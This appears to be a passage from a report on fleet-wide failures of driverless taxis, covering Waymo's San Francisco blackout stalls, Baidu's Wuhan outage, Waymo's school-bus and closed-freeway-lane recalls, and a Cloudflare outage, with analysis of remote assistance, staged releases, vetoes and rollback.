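| 5:32 pm | Fire crews go to a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their vehicles. A dispatcher who calls Waymo is still on hold at 5:53. |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire engine. |
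| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up its efforts to park cars or call them back. |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of stopped cars than at any other time that day. |

*Autonomously navigating the real world*, published by Waymo, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars spent time in the blackout area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, but even counting all of them, the cars made more than four crossings for every long stop.

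The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, though Waymo's count of retrievals includes cars parked out of the way. SFCTA also writes that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, but that figure is the number of stops. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the area, so each car stopped about twice on average.

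Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that Waymo initially refused to give the number of stops, calling it a trade secret. Three weeks later, Waymo published the number, 1,593, but not how long the stops lasted, so it is unclear whether they were a nuisance or a severe obstruction. The cars would have stood still for a total of 53 hours if each stop lasted two minutes, or 531 hours if each lasted 20.

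The city's transport agency, SFMTA, counted 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. In seven, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was 41 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. SFMTA believes these counts are too low, because staff put their regular work ahead of writing reports, but it accepts that the blackout itself caused some of the disruption.

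Tesla (2026) told the commission that its cars had completed every ride that day. Those cars had human drivers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how Tesla's driverless cars would have coped. It does illustrate that a driver who can decide on the spot never has to wait in a queue for a decision.

### How a cautious rule overloaded a shared team

Asking for confirmation at a dark junction makes sense for a single car, because the answer normally comes within seconds and a wrong turn could cause a crash. But each request also lengthens the wait for every other car in the queue, which a rule written for a single car doesn't take into account. Waymo adopted its confirmation checks during its early deployment, when the fleet was small, and found that they worked in smaller outages. They became a problem when hundreds of cars requested them in the same few square miles.

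The published totals don't fully explain the backlog, however. 7,000 crossings over 11 hours is about 11 a minute. If every crossing had needed a one-minute answer, the work would have kept only about 11 of Waymo's 70 or so agents busy. The requests must therefore have come in a burst, taken much longer than a minute each, or reached the agents slowly.

There was certainly a burst, since the trouble began only at about 5 pm. If half of the crossings had fallen within one hour and each of those had needed an answer, they would have occupied 58 agents, in addition to those serving Waymo's other cities. An agent could also have needed several minutes to judge a dark junction full of confused drivers. Even so, the real overload was milder or shorter than the one in the earlier queueing example, where 800 troubled vehicles would make about 3,200 long stops in an hour.

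Poor connections may have made the delays worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks. In a statement reproduced by Lightsource, a Waymo spokesperson attributed some late confirmations to the outage's effect on "local connectivity". Waymo's later filing mentions only the number of requests. If poor connections caused much of the delay, more agents would have helped less than Waymo's account implies.

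Another possible cause is how Waymo assigned requests. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that the industry has poor systems for ranking, queueing and reassigning requests when there are too many. He offers this as speculation, but he also noticed in pictures from that day that some robotaxis were blocking others. Suppose one car is waiting to cross a junction while another stands in the lane it needs on the far side. If an agent tells the first car to go, it still can't cross, and it may soon have to send another request. This can increase the number of requests even if no more cars arrive.

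### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which notifies the cars there of the outage. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told a city hearing in March 2026 that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as Frances Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

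The region mark addresses the cause of the backlog, because one decision replaces hundreds of separate answers. Waymo does not describe either tool as learned. A simple count of requests could trigger the alert, and an employee could mark the region on a map.

The mark also removes a human check when the streets are most chaotic. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended the cars' performance to the Chronicle and argued that they could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them act without this check. Whether he is right depends on how often agents told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone. If they nearly always let the car go, the check added delay and little safety. Waymo has not published that figure, which would be the most useful one for judging the change.

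Wrongly marking a region as having a power outage could also mislead many cars. For example, low sun may make a working red light hard to see. If a car mistook the light for a dark signal, the mark would increase its confidence in that error. An operator can limit this danger by drawing the region tightly and removing the mark as soon as power returns.

According to SFCTA, Waymo has also given its emergency-line staff more training and created a system for prioritising operational problems. The company declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has relative to its fleet, or when it would increase its capacity. The alert and the region mark should prevent the same kind of stoppage in another blackout, but they would help less in an earthquake or flood that raised many different questions at once.

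### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 pm that Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police, transport officials and company staff went to the scene. Fortune (2026) reports that over a hundred cars stopped, some on overpasses and elevated roads, and that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

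*萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* ("Apollo Go's hundred days of breakdown in Wuhan"), a 2026 Chinese commentary from 凤凰网科技, gives a slightly lower figure of 80 to 100 cars. It also describes several crashes in which drivers rear-ended stationary robotaxis. Police reported no injuries.

Passengers had very different experiences of calling for help. One told reporters that the car's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. That passenger then pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds and got out through a door that opened normally, though getting out would be a poor solution on an elevated road with fast traffic. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) ("Baidu's Apollo Go reportedly resumes service in Wuhan") reports that the system kept cutting off another passenger's emergency calls, and that this passenger rang customer service more than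 20 times before anyone answered.

There is very little official information about the cause. Police called it a suspected system failure, and customer service told the first passenger that it was a network fault. 凤凰网科技's commentary states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and then stopped as a safety measure, but it cites no official finding. City transport officials promised in April to publish the results of their investigation. By September, Baidu had still not made public the cause or its repairs, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) ("Users find Apollo Go cars available in parts of Wuhan, four months after shutdown").

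So many simultaneous stops almost certainly had a shared cause. A lost connection could explain them, but so could a fault in the cloud software or an update that made healthy cars fail a safety check, and all three would look the same from the street. Baidu has not disclosed how many cars were in service that evening, so the 100 or so that stopped could have been most of the fleet or a small part of it.

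### China's permit freeze

Baidu stopped taking bookings throughout Wuhan the next day. In late April, Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that the government had suspended new permits for driverless vehicles across the country and told local authorities to strengthen their safety reviews. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new pilots or enter more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. The suspension therefore also restricted Baidu's competitors, which may not have shared the system that failed.

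The national review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). In Wuhan, residents saw Apollo Go cars on the road again from early July, some with safety drivers. By early August, people could book rides in three districts. In September, 金融科技日报 described the service as a limited restart in the suburbs. Riders in one of the three districts could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

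The freeze stopped fleets from growing while officials looked for similar weaknesses elsewhere. But the authorities have not published a cause, so other operators and the public can't check whether the review dealt with it.

### An earlier case, and two kinds of failure

In San Francisco in May 2022, Cruise, then a General Motors company, lost touch with its entire fleet for about 20 minutes, and its staff could not use the system that normally let them move stopped cars to the side of the road. Wired reported that July that nearly 60 Cruise cars had lost contact with a company server and stopped over a period of about 90 minutes in late June. According to Fortune, city officials later flagged dozens of reports of stopped robotaxis before state regulators approved wider commercial service in August 2023.

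| Event | Apparent cause | How well established | Would more remote agents have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2022 | Lost contact with a server | Press reports based on internal messages | No |
| Waymo, San Francisco, 2025 | Too many requests at once, possibly with poor connections | Waymo's own account | Yes, wherever the connection worked |
| Baidu, Wuhan, 2026 | Loss of a shared system | Not officially confirmed | Probably not |

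When cars request help faster than remote staff can answer, the service slows but still works. Each answer frees a car, so fewer requests or faster answers help. When a shared system fails, cars can stop even on empty, well-lit roads where they need no advice. Staff may then be unable to reach them remotely, and someone has to go to them.

The San Francisco blackout darkened traffic signals, disrupted mobile networks and shut down some of Waymo's facilities. It also increased emergency calls to the city by about 40%. An operator that planned separately for busy staff, bad connections and closed facilities would underestimate the chance of facing all three at once.

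### Should Waymo have suspended service earlier?

Philip Koopman told Fortune that the San Francisco stoppages were an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many robotaxis at once. They did not look to him like a software failure in the cars, and he thought the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems.

An earlier incident supports his accusation. On 8 June 2025, the city asked driverless-car companies to keep their vehicles away from certain areas. SFMTA reports that dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line five times that afternoon, spent 38 minutes on the calls and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text. The emergency line had therefore failed six months before the December blackout, which Waymo described as a "novel challenge".

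Koopman's distinction between management and software is less convincing, because the cars stood waiting under a confirmation rule that Waymo had written into their software. Both the rule and the size of the team were design choices, and changing either would have shortened the queue.

The benefit of suspending earlier, as he proposed, depends on how quickly a suspension clears the road. Waymo let passengers finish their trips, so cars kept driving through dark junctions after 5:55 pm. If trip lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of 15 minutes, 37% of the trips under way at the suspension would still be in progress after 15 minutes, and 14% after half an hour. A suspension at 5 pm, when the requests surged, would therefore have come too late to clear the road for the ambulance that left at 5:14. One at 3 pm, when Waymo was already recalling cars, would probably have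 prevented most of the evening's trouble.

But Waymo had little sign at 3 pm that its cars would struggle, apart from the one at the substation. Its representatives told the city that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. Suspending service would also have taken away one way for people to get home when the blackout had closed at least one train station.

A sensible compromise would be to stop accepting new trips in the affected area when answers begin to slow down or the area passes a certain size, while letting other trips continue. This would cause some unnecessary suspensions, but losing a few hours of rides seems acceptable if one suspension in ten keeps an ambulance from getting stuck.

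A company can clear the roads quickly after a suspension only if it has already found enough places to park its cars. Waymo planned to bring its cars back in waves, but some of its facilities had no power. At 8:24 pm, its co-chief executive told the mayor that all the cars had pulled over or were heading back, and that streets he had asked about had been clear before 7 pm.

### Stopping as a fallback

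Smith objects to how companies use stopping as an answer to uncertainty. He has argued for four years that SAE should set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition, or safe stopped state. He thinks a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as Level 3 automation instead of Level 4. A Level 3 system relies on a person to take over when it needs help, while a Level 4 system must reach a safe state by itself.

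Reclassifying a car would make it harder for a company to present a blocked lane as a safe outcome, though it would not move the car out of the way. The main objection to a strict minimum standard is that leaving the lane can be more dangerous than staying in it, for example when the car would have to push through a crowd or cross fast traffic. Smith's comparison with a human driver mostly avoids this problem, because a human would sometimes stay in the lane too.

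His second complaint, that companies treat each car as independent, matters more for fleets. A stationary car does much more harm when others nearby have also stopped. Suppose an ambulance can take any of three separate routes, each with 20 junctions. If stopped cars block 1 junction in 1,000, all three routes are blocked on about one trip in 130,000. If they block 1 in 20, all three are blocked on about 26% of trips. Blocked junctions are 50 times as common, but the ambulance is over 30,000 times as likely to have no clear route. A stopping rule that looks safe in tests of single cars can therefore be unsafe for a fleet.

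The most direct remedy is local autonomy, the ability of each car to handle the situation without outside help. 凤凰网科技's commentary reports that a draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, would require it. If communications were unstable or remote help failed, the driving system would have to respond reasonably without relying on a remote assistant.

A time limit on waiting is a simple form of local autonomy. If cars send 100 requests a minute and none waits for more than two minutes, no more than 200 cars can be waiting at once, however few agents are on duty. When the limit expires, a car could cross if its own confidence is high enough, or turn away and park. It has to do something other than stay where it is, because otherwise it would still block the road even though it no longer counted as waiting.

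Local autonomy is also harder when a whole fleet needs it. If 100 cars lose their connection on the same ring road, they may all look for the same few places to stop. On an elevated road, the staged slowdown that Rudin and colleagues suggest for trucks would usually be safer than stopping immediately. An operator could test local autonomy by cutting the connection to one car on an ordinary day, then to a group of cars in a simulation.

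Regulators could also make such tests compulsory. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who has written on emergency planning with Smith, wants officials to require companies to take part in simulated emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive. San Francisco's agencies asked for tabletop and on-road exercises, with requirements that increase with fleet size. These exercises should include both a communications failure and a surge of requests, because an operator that is well prepared for one could still fail at the other.

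### What a learned supervisor would have changed

A learned supervisor running in many copies could probably have prevented most of the slow confirmations in San Francisco, if the cars could reach it, but its answers would also have needed to be right. If it had answered one question at each of the 7,000 crossings with an error rate of 1 in 2,000, it would have given 3 or 4 wrong answers. If unfamiliar conditions had raised the error rate to 1 in 50, it would have given 140. The cars' own checks would have caught some of these errors, such as an instruction to drive into crossing traffic. They might not have caught a misreading of a police officer's hand signals, and officers were directing traffic at some junctions that day. If every copy of the model shared that weakness, car after car could have driven out against the officer's instructions.

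Waymo's region mark removes most of the requests that a learned supervisor would, but it is far simpler, and staff can see exactly what information it sends the cars. A learned supervisor would therefore add little in a plain blackout. It could be more useful in a disruption that nobody had written a rule for, but its accuracy would also be hardest to establish beforehand in such a case.

Ordinary software could also have handled some of the triage. The city had already sent Waymo two messages to avoid the area around the Grant Avenue fire before dispatchers called about the car blocking the street, so software could have put any car inside that area at the head of the queue. A learned model that could recognise a blocked ambulance, or work out which car to move first in a jam, might still have done more good than one that only answered faster. Such a model would be more useful for the harder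 problem of robotaxis that block one another, although few past jams exist for it to learn from.

A model could also have answered the emergency line within the 30 seconds that California's rules now require, which would have saved dispatchers much of their time on hold. This might not have helped the ambulance, because dispatchers were asking when a field crew would arrive to move the car. A model in a data centre also could not have carried out the 63 or more retrievals.

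In Wuhan, the likely effect of a learned supervisor depends on what failed. If the cars lost their connection, they could not have reached a supervisor in the cloud. If the cloud software failed, a supervisor running on the same platform might have failed with it. A separate learned monitor might have caught a bad update sooner, but only if it could tell that many cars were stopping for the same reason and had the authority to halt the update. In each case, an operator that had replaced most of its staff with the model would have had fewer people to answer passengers' calls and go out to the cars.

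A model on board each car could have chosen an exit or a parking place without a connection to the company, provided that the car's own computers were unaffected. This would have helped in Wuhan only if the cars had also been allowed to keep driving after losing their connection to the cloud.

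## Case reports: wrong decisions and shared software faults

Unlike the robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan, which stopped when they should have kept moving, the cars in the robotaxi cases below drove on when they should have waited or stayed out of an area. One case began when a human supervisor gave a wrong answer. Waymo traced most of the others to driving software shared by thousands of its cars. There is no sign that a learned supervisor was involved in any of these cases.

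### Austin, 12 January 2026

At about 7:55 am, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

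After three other vehicles passed the bus, the Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before a human agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing vehicles prompted the car's question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause or published what the agent saw. Koopman expected in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report would take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or later.

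The car had correctly stopped, and the wrong answer removed its reason for staying stopped. Companies assured Senator Markey that their vehicles reject dangerous advice, but a check for obstacles would not have led the car to reject this answer, because the lane was open. The only evidence against the answer was the car's own view of the lights and stop arms, and the car had asked because it wasn't sure of that view.

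A car could still weigh an answer against its own evidence instead of treating the answer as final. Suppose that the car puts the chance of active signals at 80%, and that agents answer this question correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) = 7.5%

A car that obeyed every such answer would pass an active school bus about once in 13 times. If the car needed a "No" from two agents whose errors were independent, it would pass one about once in 600 times. But if the second agent repeated the first one's mistake 40% of the time, the rate would be once in 31. Waymo has not published how its software weighs an agent's answer.

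We can only infer how a learned supervisor would have answered. It would have had video of the same scene, in which other drivers were passing the bus as if its signals were off, and their behavior could mislead a model as well as a person. A model that misread stop arms from the far side of a wide road could also repeat the mistake at every bus in that position until someone corrected it.

### One release, 3,067 cars

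Waymo had already recalled its driving software a month earlier because the software itself had a fault involving school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, explains how the fault arose.

Waymo's cars had features that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car yielding to a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path. The older features had not caused this behaviour before the release, so testing either part alone might not have revealed the problem. Waymo does not state whether the prediction method is learned.

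The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known event came on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November. The first cars received it 44 days after the first known event, and the last received it after 56 days. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives the fleet's mileage as two million miles a week, so the cars could have driven up to 16 million miles with the fault in those 56 days.

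Waymo's monitoring detected the first event, but NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report. On the same day in Atlanta, a car had stopped for a school bus and then driven around the front of it, close to students getting off. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras. The number of known events therefore depends partly on where the cameras are, and a city without them could have had as many events as Austin.

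### Did the correction work?

By the December recall, the Austin school district had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. It reported that five occurred in November, after Waymo issued a corrective update. Some of the cars involved may not have received the update yet, since it did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November.

That explanation cannot account for later events. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March.

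Most of the incidents came after the correction, so the problem continued, but the correction may still have helped. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the correction may have been much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next six, most would have come after the correction even though the monthly rate had halved. The regulator's total is not public. At least one later incident, on East Oltorf Street, also involved a wrong answer from a person, which this software correction would not have prevented.

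The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it had done so. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused the district's request because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

Koopman thinks Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to avoid the buses. He estimates very roughly that Waymo's cars were ten times worse than human drivers at passing school buses, while Waymo says they were better. Five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, so human drivers are not a high standard, but one street is too little evidence to tell which claim is closer to the truth. A reader of Koopman's post objected that cars which save lives overall may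 be worth having even if they do worse in a few rare situations. That is a good reason not to take the whole fleet off the road, but a weak reason to refuse the district's request, which would have meant losing only a few hours of service near schools.

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway incidents are better evidence that failures in a fleet can cluster. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another filing by Waymo, describes 13 entries into freeway construction zones, 12 of them on just two days. In Phoenix, cars drove past signs that closed the ramps once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between the cones seven times on 18 May.

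Waymo says the May entries may have happened because the software did not recognise the construction zone, because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The company restricted freeway driving after the April events and again on 19 May. It then recalled the software on 3,871 cars, began updating them on 16 June and finished on 29 June.

If a car does not recognise a construction zone, nothing triggers a request for help, so a supervisor who only responded to requests could have done little. The recall added ways for remote assistance to help once a car had entered such a zone, and Waymo changed its operations to identify planned closures better. A fleet-wide monitor might have done more in May. If the seven cars arrived at different times, an alert triggered by the first could have led staff to close that stretch of road to the others. This is an inference,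 because the filing gives no times. Such a monitor could be ordinary software as easily as a learned model.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into coned-off lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The next day, another car tried to get past police who were slowing freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

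California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reported that the department considered the repeated entries an imminent hazard, and that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then paused all its freeway rides. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after* (2026).

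On 19 November Waymo filed a recall of all 4,488 of its driverless cars for the closed-lane fault. It was still working on a correction at the end of the month. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these events, so they are better evidence that its cars can make the same dangerous mistake together than of how much harm would follow.

After the June recall, Koopman questioned in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* how Waymo validates its quick fixes. The autumn incidents strengthen his case. He also asks whether a move to end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained system does most of the driving task, makes such faults harder to fix. Waymo's filings do not show whether it does.

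### A learned filter that took down websites

The closest parallel to a fleet-wide failure of a learned supervisor comes from computer networks, so it is not evidence about vehicles. Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries and protects traffic for other firms' websites, described an outage on 18 November 2025. Its system includes a learned model that scores every request by how likely it is to come from a bot. Website owners use the score to decide which requests to let in, so the model resembles a classifier that approves or refuses actions.

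The model reads a file that lists the traits, or features, it should consider. Ordinary software regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to the whole network. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on a database, and the query that builds the file began to return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software that loaded the file had a limit of 200. With the duplicates, the new file exceeded the limit, and the loading software crashed.

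The failure occurred because the model's input changed and the program around it couldn't handle the change, not because the trained model misjudged anything. The bad file's effect depended on which version of Cloudflare's traffic software a customer used. On the newer version, visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, with no error message, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away large numbers of real people.

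Customers' traffic began to fail at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem three minutes later. Finding the cause took almost three hours. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page also went down by coincidence, which led some engineers to suspect an attack. Staff stopped the bad files at 14:24. By 14:30 they had sent out a good one, and most traffic was flowing.

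| Case | What was shared | How fast it spread | How people noticed | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer in Austin | Nothing known beyond one person's answer | One car | Video, including cameras on the bus | None public |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | A software release | About four weeks | Waymo's monitoring, a media report, citations | Update over 12 days |
| Construction zones, spring 2026 | Driving software | Already across the fleet | Waymo's safety committee, within days | Freeway limits, then an update over two weeks |
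| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Driving software | Already across the fleet | Waymo and California's regulator | Freeway pause, no software correction by the end of November |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A data file for a learned filter | Seconds | Automated test | Earlier file, after about three hours |

### Releasing changes in stages

Cloudflare released new software in stages, starting with its employees' traffic and then growing shares of its customers. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that changes to settings and data files skipped those stages and reached most servers within seconds. The company wanted that speed because attackers change their tactics quickly. An operator that retrained a learned supervisor every night on the previous day's incidents would have a similar reason to skip the stages.

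A staged release works well when a fault appears immediately, as Cloudflare's did, but much less well when the fault appears only in rare situations. Waymo knows of 12 citations related to the school-bus fault, spread over about 50 days. With 3,067 cars, that is roughly one citation for every 13,000 days of driving by a single car. A two-week trial would have had only about a 3% chance of producing a citation with 30 cars, and a 28% chance with 300. Not every event leads to a citation, but even if there were five events for each one, the 30-car trial would have had only a 15% chance of finding the fault.

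The August release took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, so Waymo probably released it gradually, but the fault still reached most of the cars. For a situation this rare, replaying recorded encounters with school buses through the new software would give far more evidence per day than waiting for a few cars to encounter school buses. But replays can only cover situations that somebody has thought to record.

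Releasing updates in stages also delays good corrections. If the November update spread evenly over 12 days, the remaining exposure equaled the whole fleet driving with the old fault for another 6 days, or about 1.7 million miles. The first group to receive a release also takes on extra risk for everyone else. Cloudflare starts with customers on its free plan, and a robotaxi company could start with empty cars or cars with safety drivers.

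Operators can reduce the delay by sending out restrictions immediately and reserving staged release for new behaviour. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a 40 mph road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day. The permanent software correction was still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. Keeping cars off certain roads in heavy rain is imprecise and prevents some trips, but it takes effect much sooner than teaching the cars to judge the depth of water.

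Restrictions can also cause harm. Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025, when an urgent change meant to protect customers from a security flaw cut off 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Restrictions should therefore go through at least one quick stage, perhaps a few minutes on a small number of cars, before they reach the rest of the fleet.

### Who should be able to say no

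An independent veto is a separate check that can stop an action regardless of what the main system or the supervisor decides. In the school-bus and construction-zone faults, one reasonable goal outranked another. Cars drove past school buses to avoid blocking traffic, and may have entered construction zones to avoid other hazards. A rule that nothing could outrank, such as "never pass a school bus with its stop arm out", would have prevented the school-bus fault whenever the car could detect the arm.

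An absolute rule against crossing cones is harder to defend on a freeway, where crossing them might be the only way to avoid a crash. If engineers add an exception for emergencies, the software again has to decide which danger is greater, and that kind of decision was one of the suspected causes. A sensible compromise is to let the car cross the cones only to avoid an imminent collision, and then make it slow down and leave the closed lane as soon as it can.

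A veto also has to persist when the reason for it is no longer visible, so an order to stop should normally hold until someone cancels it. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo's second November recall followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November.

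In Austin, a useful veto would have applied to the agent's answer too. Once a car had stopped for what might be an active school bus, it could need stronger evidence to leave than it needed to stop, such as two agreeing answers or a clear view of retracted stop arms. Cars would wait longer behind buses that had simply parked, and getting a second answer would take up another agent's time, which matters most in a surge of requests. For school buses these drawbacks seem acceptable, because an unnecessary wait usually does little harm, while leaving too early could kill a child.

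A second copy of a learned supervisor would add little to such a veto, but a detector trained only on school-bus signals might add more. No public trial has tested such a pairing on remote assistance, so this is an inference.

### Rolling back

Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. Cloudflare staff spent nearly three hours looking for the cause of the fault, then restored most traffic about six minutes after stopping the bad files. Faster diagnosis, or a rule that automatically reverts recent changes before anyone understands the fault, would have saved much more time than faster transmission. However, such a rule would sometimes undo good changes because of an unrelated problem.

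Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes what the company built over the following months. Most changes to settings now spread gradually, and the system reverses them if traffic suffers. If a program can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one. If there is no good file, the program can either let traffic through or block it, depending on which is less harmful. A bot filter can usually let traffic through, but a learned supervisor that approves manoeuvres would need to block many requests when it fails, which would leave cars waiting, as in the San Francisco blackout.

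Staff also need a way to reach the controls when the main system is down. During both outages, Cloudflare's own security tools blocked some engineers from reaching the systems they needed to repair. The company has since built backup access to 18 key services and held a drill with more than 200 people. A robotaxi operator could have the same problem if its staff could switch off the learned supervisor only through the supervisor itself or the platform it ran on.

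This work took more than two quarters and carried its own risks. Cloudflare (2026) reports that another outage, on 20 February 2026, began with a change made as part of the same programme. The change was meant to replace a risky manual task with an automatic one.

Rollback doesn't help when no earlier version was safe. The construction-zone recall covers software dating back to March 2022, so Waymo had no obvious safe version to return to, and the quick response available was to keep the cars off freeways. By contrast, the school-bus behaviour appeared with a single release. Returning to the previous release in October might have removed it sooner than a new correction did, but it would also have undone whatever else the August release had improved. Waymo didn't discuss that option in its filing.

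A learned supervisor could be harder to roll back than either. Motional trains its vehicles on plans that its human agents have reviewed. If an operator did the same with a model's answers, a systematic error could pass into the vehicles' own software before anyone noticed it. Restoring the old supervisor would leave that error in the vehicles, so engineers would also have to find the affected answers and retrain the driving system without them. This is an inference, but recording which model gave each answer would be an easy precaution.
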